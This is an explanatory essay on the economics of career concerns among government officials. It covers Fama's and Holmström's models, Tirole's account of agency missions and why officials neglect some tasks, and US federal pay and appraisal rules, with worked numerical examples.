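# Career concerns of government officials and the missions of their agencies

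## Why would a career motivate a government official?

Career concerns are the incentives people have because their present performance affects their future jobs, promotions or re-election. Economists use the idea to explain how people behave when their pay does not depend on results. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives the example of a lawyer at the US Department of Justice. Her salary is the same whichever cases she brings, but superiors and law firms will look at her record when deciding whom to promote or hire. She therefore tries to win as many cases as she can. She puts little effort into considering whether her choice of cases makes economic sense, since nobody who might promote or hire her judges her on that.

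A government lawyer's record matters as evidence of her talent, a lasting ability that nobody knows for certain and that others try to infer from performance. Economists call the people who make this inference the market. It includes everyone whose opinion of an official's talent decides the official's future, such as a law firm, a head of department or an electorate. A bonus for each conviction would be an explicit incentive, a reward written into a contract. The lawyer's hope of a better job is an implicit incentive, because the reward depends on what others come to believe about her.

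How strongly that hope motivates her depends partly on her discount factor, the weight, usually from 0 to 1, that she puts on a future reward relative to a present one. At 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 to her today. The market also learns what to expect of ambitious lawyers. In an equilibrium, her behaviour is best for her given the market's expectations, and those expectations are correct. If everyone knows that young prosecutors work late, she won't improve her reputation by working late, but she will still harm it by going home at five.

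Tirole lists three ways to motivate a self-interested employee: formal rewards for measured results, supervision, and career concerns. He argues that government is poorly suited to using formal rewards. Career concerns may therefore matter even more in government than in business, and he suggests that they are the main motivation for civil servants and politicians.

### Why government pay varies so little with results

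Incentives are low-powered when pay varies little with measured results, as it does in the US federal government. The grade of the post largely determines the salary, which averages $112,456 according to *Compensation, Performance & Leave* (2026), a data page of the US Office of Personnel Management. Supervisors can add an award for a good year. *Guidance on Awards for Federal Employees* (Kupor, 2025), by the office's director, reports that awards in fiscal year 2024 averaged 2.4% of salary for staff rated "Fully Successful" and 4.2% for those with the higher rating "Outstanding". On the average salary, the difference is about $2,000 a year. A few senior executives can win far more, since the top presidential award pays 35% of salary, though the government paused it for 2025.

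Tirole attributes the weak link between officials' pay and their performance to the goals of public agencies, the lack of anything to compare the agencies with, differing preferences among the people they serve, and the division of control over them.

Tying pay to performance is harder in a government agency than in a company because some of the agency's goals can't be measured and nobody has specified how much weight each should get. A company's owners want profit, which earnings or the share price measure fairly well. The State Department's task includes "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", which nobody can measure reliably. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if it could measure both pollution and cost, a bonus formula would have to specify how much cost a given reduction in pollution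 justifies, and the right amount changes with the available technology, unemployment and even the weather. Tirole points out that if someone wrote down explicit weights, an agency with several goals could reward its staff for social welfare as easily as a firm rewards its managers for profit. Without those weights, and with some goals unmeasured, strong rewards for the measurable goals do harm. Tax collectors who earn more by collecting more will annoy taxpayers, and a postal service that cuts costs while keeping delivery times constant will make more mistakes.

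Comparing a firm with its competitors helps its owners tell bad management from bad luck. If General Motors has a poor year and Ford does not, the car market is probably not to blame. The Internal Revenue Service can compare one tax collector with another, but the service as a whole can be compared only with the tax authorities of other countries. This reason applies to some agencies more than others. Public hospitals and schools often have private competitors, and several agencies may pursue the same drug dealers.

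Shareholders broadly agree on what they want over time, whereas citizens disagree with each other and change their minds. For example, what counts as the best level of pollution depends on whom the EPA regards as its constituency, and an election can change the answer. If an agency set up a ten-year bonus scheme for cleaning up rivers, the next government might think it rewarded the wrong thing. It is therefore hard for agencies to make the long-term promises that strong incentives for long-term work require.

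Control over agencies is also dispersed. A company's small shareholders can rely on large shareholders, banks and a board of directors to watch the managers. Congressional committees act as the board for a US agency, and they are active. Tirole cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found that the director of the FBI met them more than eighteen times a year. But committee members have their own aims, and an election is an imprecise way to control an agency, since it replaces a whole government rather than the head of one failing agency. This is the weakest of the four arguments, and Tirole concedes that he has little to say about it and that supervision may play as large a part in government as in companies.

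He presents all of these as differences of degree. Some readers objected that public employees are more socially motivated than others, so the comparison with companies fails. Other readers thought he had exaggerated the contrast.

The US government is still trying to strengthen its explicit incentives. OPM reports that 59.9% of federal employees were rated above "Fully Successful" in fiscal year 2025, and Kupor told agencies to reserve at least 60% of their bonus money for the top two ratings. A year later, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor 2026) announced rules that allow OPM to impose a standard distribution of ratings across agencies. The rules have been in force since 6 August 2026. Supervisors at the State Department may therefore have to draw sharper distinctions among their staff, although they will have no better measure of the country's long-range security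 than before.

Career prospects can motivate an official even when nobody can measure performance well enough to pay a bonus on it. A bonus contract has to describe good performance in advance, in terms that a third party could later check, whereas a future employer needs only an impression. The career models accordingly assume performance that everyone can see but that no contract can specify. Much professional work is like this; lawyers, for example, can often tell a well-argued case when they read one. Career prospects motivate less, though, when an official's record is unclear, because employers will not rely on it much.

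### From company managers to civil servants

The idea began with private firms. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, addressed an old worry that managers who do not own the large corporations they run will take perks and work short hours at the shareholders' expense. Fama argued that the labour market discourages this. Poor results may not reduce a manager's current pay, but they lower what employers will offer later, so the manager has a reason to perform well even if the contract does not mention results.

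Fama gave three conditions under which later wage changes make managers bear the full cost of their slacking. Managers' talents and their taste for an easy life must be uncertain and liable to change, so that employers always have something to learn about them. Employers must make sensible use of past performance when they set wages. The wage changes over the rest of a career must be large enough to cancel the gain from slacking. Fama admitted that stating the last condition so generally amounts to assuming the result, and he worked through examples to give it substance.

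In one model, the market pays a manager each year what it expects the manager to produce, and it revises that expectation as results come in. A share 1 − φ of any year's output feeds into the next year's wage, φ(1 − φ) into the wage after that, φ²(1 − φ) into the following one, and so on. These shares add up to 1. The number φ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when luck and measurement error affect the results more. If φ = 0.5 and a manager slacks off and produces $100 less this year, the manager loses $50 of next year's wage, $25 of the wage after that, then $12.50, and so on. These losses eventually add up to the whole $100, so the manager gains nothing by slacking off.

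That result holds only if the manager is patient and has a long career ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager values the same losses at only about $82. With φ = 0.9 and five years left before retirement, they come to about $41 even without discounting. If Tirole is right that the results of government work are hard to measure, the losses for many officials will be closer to $41 than to $100.

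Fama wrote that expected wage changes can be too weak to deter slacking or outright theft, and can also be stronger than necessary. A young economist, for example, may have more to lose from a bad article than the publisher does. Fama also wrote that governments and universities can forecast their staffing needs more reliably than companies can, so they can offer long contracts cheaply and will tend to attract cautious people. If an official has a secure post and a salary set by grade, this year's work will hardly affect next year's pay, so a career incentive has to work through promotion or through leaving.

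Bengt Holmström tested Fama's claim with a formal model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999, first published in 1982) and found that it holds under narrow assumptions. Managers must be indifferent to risk and value the future as much as the present. Their talent must also keep changing, because once employers know exactly how able a manager is, the manager has no reason to impress them. Holmström also showed that career motives can do damage, because managers care about the return on their own reputation, which may have little to do with the financial return their firms care about.

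Tirole took the idea to government in the Hicks lecture, which he gave at Oxford on 29 April 1992. Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1994) is the journal version. He drew four conditions from Holmström's model for career concerns to work on an official, and the Justice Department lawyer shows what each of them demands:

- The people who decide her future must be able to see her performance. A trial in open court passes this test more easily than a wise decision not to prosecute.
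- Her performance must tell them something about how she would do in later jobs.
- She must care enough about the future. A lawyer on the point of retirement has little reason to impress anyone.
- Showing her ability must not cost her too much effort.

Tirole then developed the lecture's sketch into a fuller theory in two papers with Mathias Dewatripont and Ian Jewitt. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* shows that better information about performance can weaken implicit incentives as well as strengthen them, an important difference from explicit incentives. Closer measurement of officials therefore will not necessarily make them work harder for their reputations. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* applies the theory to government agencies and their missions, the tasks on which officials concentrate and by which the market judges them.

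### Who is watching

An official usually has more than one audience, and these audiences may value different things. Superiors matter most to an official who wants promotion within the service. Tirole describes a defence programme officer whose superiors judge him on whether his programmes get started and keep going. He has little incentive to control their costs, and because he doesn't, his superiors learn little about him from the cost figures and continue to ignore them.

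Private employers can offer far more money than any federal award, which makes the $2,000 difference between a good rating and an excellent one a small incentive by comparison. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) reports that the top salary of a federal prosecutor with ten years' experience is about $190,000. Partners at leading law firms earn roughly $550,000 without a share in the firm's equity and about $1.9 million with one. Of the 1,053 prosecutors in the paper's data, all of whom had handled corporate cases in or near the largest legal markets, 460 left for private practice.

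It is harder to tell what such employers reward. Boylan and Long (2005), in *Salaries, Plea Rates, and the Career Objectives of Federal Prosecutors*, found that prosecutors took cases to trial more often in districts where private lawyers earned more. They argue that these districts attract people who want trial experience to help them get a private job later. Consistent with this, prosecutors in those districts left sooner, and those with more trial experience were more likely to join large firms. These prosecutors seem to have wanted time in court rather than the wins that Tirole's lawyer pursues. However, the evidence comes from comparing districts, and districts with rich law firms may also differ in other ways, including the kinds of cases that arise there.

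Officials may also want to impress their professional peers, which can lead colleagues in the same agency to approach their work differently. At the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, lawyers stress the legal side of a case and economists stress the economic side. Tirole suggests that the lawyers may want to show their skill to law firms, and the economists to academics and consultants. Training alone could produce the same difference.

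Voters matter most directly to politicians, whom Tirole counts among government officials. A minister who wants another term depends on millions of voters, few of whom will follow any one decision closely. The condition that performance be visible is therefore much harder to meet for a minister than for a lawyer whose superior works nearby.

All of these audiences influence officials only because officials expect to want something from them later. An AI system that did the lawyer's work might have no next job to seek. Which behaviours in the models result from career concerns, and would an AI system without a career show them?

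## How does uncertainty about talent create an incentive to work?

In Holmström's model, an official works hard because nobody yet knows how able she is. How hard she works depends on how much this year's results will change the market's opinion of her.

### A career of two years

The simplest version of the model covers two years. Take the Justice Department lawyer again. Her performance in the first year, y, is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck:

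y = θ + a + ε

Neither she nor the market knows her talent, θ, but both know that talent among lawyers like her follows a bell curve with average m and variance (a measure of spread) σθ². Only she observes her effort, a. The last term, ε, is noise from luck and measurement error, with an average of zero and a variance of σε². Everyone sees the total, but nobody can see how much each part contributed.

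In the second year, employers pay her what they expect her to produce. She will make no effort in that year, because there is no third year in which to benefit, so her wage equals her expected talent. To estimate it, the market takes her first-year performance and subtracts the effort it believes she made, a*. What remains is talent plus noise. If this is higher than m, the market raises its estimate of her talent, but only part of the way, since some of the difference is probably luck:

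expected talent = m + k(y − a* − m), where k = σθ²/(σθ² + σε²)

The number k is the share of any surprise that the market attributes to talent. It is close to 1 when lawyers differ widely in talent and luck matters little.

An extra unit of effort raises her performance by one unit and her next wage by k. That wage is a year away, so today it is worth δk to her, where δ is her discount factor. She works harder until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in:

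marginal cost of effort = δσθ²/(σθ² + σε²)

Suppose that her disutility from effort is a²/2, so her marginal disutility is a. With δ = 0.9, σθ² = 4 and σε² = 1, the market attributes 80% of a surprise to talent, and her effort is 0.72. If her work is harder to judge, so that σε² = 4, the share falls to 50% and her effort to 0.45. The efficient level is 1 in both cases, because each unit of effort adds one unit of performance and the marginal disutility is below one until a = 1.

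Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 5*, attributes the shortfall to two "leakages". The reward comes a year late, which alone would reduce her effort from 1 to 0.9. The market also credits part of her effort to luck, which lowers it further to 0.72. Her talent doesn't change this result, even if she knows how able she is, because an hour of work adds as much to a brilliant lawyer's performance as to a mediocre one's.

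### Working hard without fooling anyone

The lawyer works to look more talented than she is. Economists call this signal jamming, a term for any action that distorts the information another party receives. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (2026) names Holmström's paper as a classic on the subject, along with one by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1986) on firms that try to drive out their rivals.

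In equilibrium, a lawyer's effort does not mislead the market about her talent. Suppose that average talent is 10 and the market expects effort of 0.72. It then expects an average lawyer's performance to be 10.72, and on average it is. The market subtracts the 0.72 and correctly concludes that her talent is about 10. Her reputation is no better than it would be if nobody made an effort and everyone knew it.

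She still has to work, a position Holmström compares to a rat race. If she did nothing, her performance would average 10, and the market would attribute 80% of the 0.72 shortfall to a lack of talent. Her next wage would fall by about 0.58, a loss worth 0.52 to her today, while the effort she saved would have cost her only 0.26. She would also be worse off doing more than the market expects, since raising her effort to 1 would bring her an extra 0.20 and cost her an extra 0.24.

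How employers set first-year pay determines whether she is paid for this effort. In Holmström's competitive market, employers expect her effort of 0.72 and add it to her wage in advance. A government salary set by grade probably doesn't adjust this way, and Tirole considers fixed first-year pay a good approximation for civil servants. The agency then gets the extra work without paying for it, and the official would be better off if nobody expected it of her.

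This incentive requires a good deal of reasoning from both sides. *Career concerns incentives* (Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, 2009) tested whether people reason this way in a laboratory experiment with 84 students. Some played managers, each with a random ability between 0 and 19 that nobody could see. Each manager chose and paid for a level of effort, also between 0 and 19. The other students played firms, which bid for the managers and earned the manager's ability minus the wage. Effort produced nothing for the firms and only inflated the result they saw.

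When the firms saw only the sum of ability and effort, managers chose an average effort of 6.96. When they saw ability separately, which made effort pointless, the average was 4.17. The theory predicts this drop, but it also predicts zero effort in the second case, and managers chose zero only 40% of the time. Koch and colleagues attribute the remaining effort to mistakes, which became less common over the twelve rounds. The firms' average estimates of ability were close to the truth, so they allowed for the managers' effort. However, the most optimistic firm tended to win the bidding and overpay.

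An earlier experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka had found the opposite, that people worked harder when employers could see effort and ability separately. Koch and colleagues attributed this to repeated gift exchange, in which workers could use visible effort to signal something about themselves. This motive may also operate in government, where officials' effort is often visible to their colleagues and useful to their agency. The newer experiment isolates signal jamming better, but its setting is less like an office.

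The market may also be wrong about how able people are. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li 2025) models a market that underestimates a group's ability and never revises that belief. When members of the group do well, the market concludes that their effort must be unusually productive. Managers who value effort then assess the group more closely, which makes its members work even harder. If the market rewards only ability, members of the group work more than equally able colleagues and earn less. An official in such a group can't correct the mistake by performing well, because the market credits her good results to her effort.

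### Why effort fades over a career

As the market learns about the lawyer's talent over a longer career, it gives each new result less weight. Suppose her talent never changes, and the market initially knows as much about her as one year's result would reveal. (In Holmström's terms, the initial belief and a single result have the same precision, which is 1 divided by the variance.) The first result then gets a weight of 1/2 in the market's estimate of her talent. The second gets 1/3, because the market already has two equally good pieces of evidence, and the tenth gets only 1/11.

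Each result also stays on her record. Her first year makes up half of the estimate behind her second wage, a third of the estimate behind her third wage, a quarter of the next, and so on. In a career with no fixed end, and with the same cost of effort as before, her effort in year t is:

a = δ/(t + 1) + δ²/(t + 2) + δ³/(t + 3) + …

With δ = 0.9, this gives the following path:

| Year | Weight of that year's result in the next estimate | Effort (efficient level = 1) |
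|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1/21 | 0.32 |

In a two-year career she never works too much, but in this longer one she does for the first three years, because a single good year raises many later wages. From the fourth year she works too little. The Nobel Prize (2016) summary of Holmström's research describes the same pattern, in which people starting out may work excessively hard and older people tend to slack off. Acemoglu illustrates it by contrasting assistant professors with tenured colleagues. Holmström cited one study of productivity by age that weakly supported it.

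Her motivation declines at the same rate whether her results have been good or bad, because both reduce the market's uncertainty about her talent equally fast.

*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu 2018) corrects an error in Holmström's published formula. The sum started one year too early, as if this year's effort could raise this year's wage, which employers pay in advance. In the example above, the uncorrected formula would put first-year effort at 2.56. Heinsalu also found a few other errors and some missing assumptions, but Holmström's results remain qualitatively the same.

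### What keeps the incentive alive

Career concerns can last if talent changes. A prosecutor who was excellent at fraud trials may turn out to be a poor manager, or may fall behind when the law changes. Holmström represents this by adding a small random change to her talent each year. Old results then become less informative, and eventually the market learns just enough from each new result to replace the knowledge that has gone out of date. From then on the newest result always has the same weight, 1 − φ, where φ is the number from Fama's model. Holmström's condition for effort becomes:

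marginal cost of effort = δ(1 − φ)/(1 − δφ)

The value of φ depends on how much talent changes from year to year relative to the noise. If the variance of those changes is half the variance of the noise, φ is 0.5 and effort settles at 0.82, which is where the $82 in Fama's example comes from. If the variance of the changes is one-ninetieth of the variance of the noise, φ is 0.9 and effort settles at 0.47.

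By Holmström's Proposition 1, this long-run effort never exceeds the efficient level, and it reaches that level if the official values the future as much as the present (δ = 1) and her talent keeps changing. Otherwise, it is closer to the efficient level when she is more patient, when her talent changes more and when her results contain less noise. With δ = 1, even a tiny amount of change is enough. When talent changes that little, the market gives each new result very little weight, but the result affects her wages for a very long time, and a perfectly patient official doesn't mind waiting.

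Heinsalu points out that if an endless career has no discounting (δ = 1), the official's total payoff is infinite whatever she does, so no choice is best. Holmström's conclusions still hold if one defines her effort as the level at which marginal cost equals marginal benefit. The case of δ = 1 is best read as a limit that very patient officials approach.

The efficiency result also requires talent and effort simply to add up, and the market to value each unit of talent equally. Holmström shows what can go wrong if employers give the ablest people the jobs in which ability matters most. Looking slightly more able then brings a disproportionately better job, and people work harder than their present output justifies. Government promotion ladders have something of this shape, since an able head of division affects far more decisions than an able junior lawyer. Holmström also mentions students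 who work hard for good grades even where the work itself produces nothing. (A manager's concern for reputation can distort the choice of risks too, which he analyses separately.)

Additivity also keeps the model simple, because it leaves only one equilibrium. According to *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025), most of the literature has kept the additive form and so has largely avoided cases where more than one expectation could prove correct.

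### When better information weakens effort

In the two-year model, less noise always means more effort. Dewatripont and colleagues show that this isn't true of information in general. Their formula covers any relationship between talent, effort and performance:

marginal cost of effort = δ × cov(θ, fₐ/f)

Here f is the probability of a particular result given the official's effort, and fₐ is the rate at which that probability changes when she works a little harder. The likelihood ratio, fₐ/f, is positive for results that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The covariance, cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A career motivates effort to the extent that the results that effort makes more likely are also those that talented people tend to achieve. In the two-year model, the likelihood ratio is (y − m − a)/(σθ² + σε²). Its covariance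 with talent is σθ²/(σθ² + σε²), which gives the earlier answer.

A similar formula applies to bonuses, with the value of the bonus to the official in place of her talent. An employer designing a bonus scheme can leave out any information that would weaken it, but the market can't commit to ignoring what it knows. Extra information can therefore reduce career incentives, even though it would never harm a well-designed bonus contract.

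The effect of extra information on effort depends on whether it concerns luck or talent. Suppose the Justice Department published a reliable measure of how difficult each lawyer's cases were. The market could then allow for much of the luck in a lawyer's record. If this reduced the variance of the noise from 4 to 1, her effort would rise from 0.45 to 0.72. Suppose instead that the department published the results of a demanding entrance exam. The market would know more about her talent before she did any work and would rely less on her record. If the exam reduced the uncertainty about her talent from a variance of 4 to 1, with a noise variance of 1, her effort would fall from 0.72 to 0.45.

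Even a more detailed report of the same performance can reduce effort. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a student whose grade is her talent plus her effort. Her talent is 0, 1 or 5, with equal probability, and she does not know which. She can work (effort of 1) or not (effort of 0), and working lowers her payoff by, say, 1/2. Employers value her at her expected talent.

If employers see the exact grade, she doesn't work. Suppose they expect her not to. Working helps her only if her talent is 0, because her grade of 1 then makes her look like someone with a talent of 1. If her talent is 1 or 5, working gives her a grade of 2 or 6, and employers can infer her true talent. She therefore has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1, which isn't worth a cost of 1/2. The result is the same if employers expect her to work.

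Now suppose that employers learn only whether she passed, and that the pass mark is 1. If they expect her to work, they expect everyone to pass, and they value a student who passes at the average talent, 2. If she doesn't work, she has a one-in-three chance of failing and revealing that her talent is 0, so her expected value falls from 2 to 4/3. This loss of 2/3 is more than the cost of working, so she works. Passing helps her because it puts her in the same group as the students with a talent of 5.

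The example depends on the large gap between talents of 1 and 5. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that exact grades produce more effort than pass/fail when talent and noise follow smoother distributions, including the bell curve. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) finds that the best rating depends on how effort affects the likelihood of extreme results. If effort makes extreme results more likely, the rating that produces the most effort hides differences among the poorest performances. An agency would therefore need to know a lot about its work to predict whether a pass/fail appraisal would reduce its staff's effort.

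Colleagues' results can have the same effect as the entrance exam. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, studies employees whose talents are related, perhaps because the same people recruited and trained them. If the lawyer's colleagues do well, the market raises its opinion of her too, and it relies less on her own record. Publishing everything produces the most effort when there is one employee, but generally not when there are several and each employee's market sees only the rating meant for it.

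The US government's new rules allow a standard distribution of ratings across agencies. According to Yildirim, a person's rating should fall with their colleagues' success when individual results are precise, and rise with it when individual results are noisy. Individual results at the State Department seem noisy, which counts against a forced ranking of diplomats. But colleagues also share luck, such as a budget cut or a war, which strengthens the case for comparing them with each other. It is unclear from the theory alone which effect is larger.

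### Tirole's four conditions in the model

Each of Tirole's four conditions for careers to motivate officials corresponds to part of the two-year model. Visibility corresponds to the variance of the noise, σε². If the lawyer's superiors hear about her cases only through rumour, so that σε² rises from 1 to 36, her effort falls from 0.72 to 0.09.

The model assumes that the same talent produces results in both years, which makes present performance relevant to later jobs. If only half of the prosecutor's talent would be useful to her next employer, her effort falls by half, to 0.36.

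The discount factor measures how forward-looking she is, and if it falls to 0.5, her effort falls to 0.40. If each level of effort is twice as burdensome to her, she chooses half as much.

The formula multiplies visibility, relevance and patience, so strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. An ambitious thirty-year-old in an office whose results nobody can see has almost no career incentive to work hard. The same is true of a prosecutor whose every trial is in the newspapers but who plans to retire soon.

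## Why do officials pursue one mission and neglect others?

In Holmström's model, a lawyer who made no effort would still reveal her talent, because her performance is her talent plus her effort. In many tasks, however, talent shows only when the person makes an effort. If a Justice Department lawyer never considers whether her cases make economic sense, the economic quality of those cases shows almost nothing about how well she understands economics. Employers therefore have no reason to judge her by it, and since they don't, she has no reason to improve it. Tirole uses this circle to explain why officials concentrate on one part of their job, their mission, and neglect other parts that may matter as much to the public.

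### Talent that shows only through effort

Tirole replaces Holmström's sum with a product:

x = θe

Here x is performance, θ is talent and e is effort. Talent can't be negative, and its average is θ̄. The rest of the two-year model stays the same, including this year's fixed pay, except that Tirole leaves out luck at first.

Suppose the market expects an official to make no effort. Anyone who makes no effort has a performance of zero, however able they are, so the market learns nothing about ability and offers everyone the average wage, θ̄. Since her performance won't affect that offer, she doesn't work, and the market's expectation proves correct. Tirole calls this the unfocused equilibrium.

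If she worked anyway, she would surprise the market with a positive result. The equilibrium holds only if the market doesn't take that result as evidence of exceptional talent. Tirole at first assumes this, but he prefers a version in which luck also affects performance, because a market that expects no effort then has good reason to attribute any result to luck.

Now suppose that the market expects a positive level of effort, e*. It estimates her talent by dividing her performance by e*, so if she chooses e she will appear to have a talent of θe/e*. She doesn't know θ, but on average this comes to θ̄e/e*. Each extra unit of effort therefore raises her expected wage by θ̄/e*, which is worth δθ̄/e* to her today. She works until the marginal cost of effort, g′(e), reaches that value. In equilibrium the market's expectation is correct, so e = e* and

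g′(e)e = δθ̄

Only one positive level of effort satisfies this equation, and Tirole calls the outcome the focused equilibrium. If average talent and the discount factor both equal 1 and the marginal cost of effort is 0.4e, then 0.4e² = 1 and her effort is about 1.58.

An official who doesn't know her own talent prefers the unfocused equilibrium. As in Holmström's model, employers allow for the effort they expect when they judge her talent, so her expected wage next year is θ̄ in both equilibria. The focused equilibrium only adds the disutility of effort, which is 0.5 in this example. Her agency prefers the focused equilibrium, in which she works. If employers paid her in advance for the 1.58 units they expected, instead of a fixed salary, she would prefer it too.

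The second equilibrium arises because talent is multiplied by effort. Dewatripont and colleagues note in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that there can be several equilibria when talent and effort make each other more productive.

### Two tasks competing for attention

Most agencies have more than one goal, so an official has to choose where to direct her effort as well as how much to make. Tirole compares her to a student who can study mathematics, Latin or both, when the two subjects are equally difficult and equally useful to society. If universities select on mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Latin grades are then a poor measure of ability, so universities are right to ignore them. If universities selected on Latin grades instead, that arrangement would sustain itself equally well.

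A numerical example shows how much effort each arrangement produces. An official divides her effort between two tasks, and her performance on each is her talent times the effort she puts into it, plus noise. Talent and noise are normally distributed. Average talent, the discount factor and all the variances equal 1, and the marginal cost of effort is 0.4 times her total effort, e.

If the market watches only one task and expects effort of e on it, an extra unit of performance raises its estimate of her talent by e/(1 + e²). Average talent is 1, so an extra unit of effort raises performance by one unit on average. She works until e/(1 + e²) = 0.4e, which gives 1 + e² = 2.5 and effort of about 1.22.

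If the market expects her to divide her effort equally, an extra unit of performance on either task raises its estimate of her talent by only e/(2 + e²). She then works until 2 + e² = 2.5, so her total effort is about 0.71. Dividing the effort halves the contribution of talent to each result but doesn't reduce the noise, so the market learns less about her and gives her less credit. She therefore works less, which makes her results even less informative.

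| What the market expects | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Cost to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on task 1 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All effort on task 2 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| An equal division | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her expected wage is the same in every row. A mission thus raises total effort by over 70% compared with an equal division, but one task gets no effort.

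Whether the public gains from a mission depends on how much it needs both tasks. If a unit of the official's effort is equally valuable on either task, the mission is better. Suppose instead that effort has diminishing returns, so that the public benefit from each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. The mission then yields a benefit of 1.11 and the equal division yields 1.19, even though the official who divides her effort does much less work. The public would benefit most, at 1.56, if she put in the mission's total effort of 1.22 but divided it equally, but no market expectation would lead her to do so.

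Tirole quotes a list of neglected tasks from *Bureaucracy*, Wilson's 1989 book on American agencies. The list includes diplomats who take little interest in embassy security and CIA officers who worry too little about counterintelligence. Navy admirals who built their careers on aircraft carriers don't press for more minesweepers, and engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, think harder about efficient generators than about conservation. Wilson presents this neglect as a drawback of a strong sense of mission.

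The model fits the list, but other explanations do too. In a good year for embassy security, nothing happens, which is weak evidence of anyone's talent even if they worked hard. The admirals may sincerely believe in carriers after spending their careers on them. Tirole uses the cases as illustrations and does not test his argument against these alternatives.

### Why a balanced mission is hard to sustain

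A composite mission divides effort between several tasks, as the public would usually like. It is an equilibrium in the example above, but Tirole shows that it is very unstable.

When the market expects the official to divide her effort equally between the tasks, it gives the same credit for performance on either one. She then has no career reason to choose an equal division over any other, since her prospects depend only on her total effort. If she even slightly prefers one task, she will put all her effort into it. The market's expectation is then wrong, so the composite equilibrium no longer exists.

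A small tilt in employers' expectations would have the same effect. Suppose they expect effort of 0.4 on task 1 and 0.3 on task 2. They will learn more from task 1, so they will raise their estimate of the official's talent by 0.32 for each extra unit of performance there, but by only 0.24 on task 2. She would then drop task 2 altogether, so no unequal division of effort across both tasks can be an equilibrium. A single mission is much more robust, because an official whose employers watch only task 1 would need a strong liking for task 2 to give up the credit she gets for task 1.

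This instability depends on the assumption that officials mind only how much they work in total, not how they divide their effort among tasks. Holmström and Milgrom mostly made the same assumption in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, when they studied bonuses for workers with several tasks. The assumption fits an official who has a fixed number of hours and no strong feelings about how to spend them. An official who quickly tires of doing the same thing would vary her work anyway, and a balanced mission could then remain stable despite small preferences and small errors in expectations.

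How success reveals talent also matters. Tirole considers a case in which officials of low ability always fail at both tasks, so one success proves high ability. Suppose that an able official succeeds at a task 80% of the time if she works on it full-time, and 40% of the time if she works on it half-time. If she works on only one task, she has an 80% chance of proving her ability. If she divides her time equally between both, her chance of at least one success is only 64%, so she will concentrate on one.

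If only success at both tasks proved high ability, the official would divide her effort, because she would then have a 16% chance of succeeding at both, compared with none if she concentrated on one. Composite missions should therefore be more common in jobs where one conspicuous failure ruins a reputation than in those where one conspicuous success makes it. One such failure may ruin the reputation of the head of a prison service, who has to prevent both escapes and riots.

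### When outsiders can't identify the mission

A mission is fuzzy when outsiders can't be certain what it is. In Tirole's version, half of an agency's officials pursue one task and half pursue another, and the market doesn't know who is doing which. He finds that officials work less under a fuzzy mission than under a clear one in all the examples he had developed with Dewatripont, even though each official still concentrates on one task.

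A simple example shows why. Half of the officials are able, and employers pay each official according to the probability that she is able. An able official who works on a task succeeds at it 80% of the time. An official who lacks ability or neglects the task succeeds 20% of the time.

Under a clear mission, an official who succeeds at the task has an 80% chance of being able, and one who fails has a 20% chance. Her reputation is therefore 60 percentage points higher if she succeeds than if she fails.

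Now suppose the market doesn't know whether she worked on task 1 or task 2, and she succeeds at task 1 and fails at task 2. The market believes with 80% probability that task 1 was her mission, but she may have worked on task 2, failed at it and succeeded at task 1 by luck. The market therefore puts the chance that she is able at 68% rather than 80%. An official who fails at her real task may also benefit from a lucky success at the one she neglected. Averaged over these cases, success at her real task improves her reputation by about 0.41 instead of 0.6.

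The official doesn't know whether she is able, so she expects working to raise her chance of success from 20% to 50%. The effort is worth 0.18 to her under a clear mission and about 0.12 under a fuzzy one. If the burden of working is 0.15, she works only under the clear mission, when outsiders know what she is trying to do.

In this example, the first success raises the market's estimate from 20% to 68%, but a second raises it only to 80%. Tirole says this is why fuzzy missions can be equilibria. The market's estimate depends mostly on an official's best performance, so she concentrates on achieving one good result.

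Dewatripont and colleagues prove a more general version for an exponential distribution of talent, in which many people have modest ability and a few have a great deal. If performance depends on talent times effort, adding a chance that the official never pursued the task can only weaken her incentives, whatever form the noise takes.

### What this implies for how agencies work

In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont and colleagues find that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when the missions are fuzzy. According to Part I, this analysis relies on the finding that vaguer information reduces effort if effort improves the visible outcome and the market takes a better outcome as a sign of greater talent.

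That condition holds for a lawyer who wins cases, but not for every job. In Part I's example, an employer can see only how worn a worker's machine is, so she runs it less to appear talented at looking after it. An inspector who finds more violations may likewise make her district look badly run. If the market judged her by the number of violations, a clearer view of her results would make her less diligent.

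Part II also shows that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. A government that can't rely on its officials' ambitions to make them work has more reason to supervise them closely. Supervision takes up officials' time. Tirole cites an estimate that the manager of a US weapons programme spends 30 to 50% of his time defending it within the Defense Department and before Congress.

A simple comparison of agencies would not easily confirm this prediction. Politicians who disagree about an agency's purpose will tend to give it several goals and will also want to interfere in its decisions. Agencies with many missions would then have little autonomy even if career concerns did not affect officials' effort.

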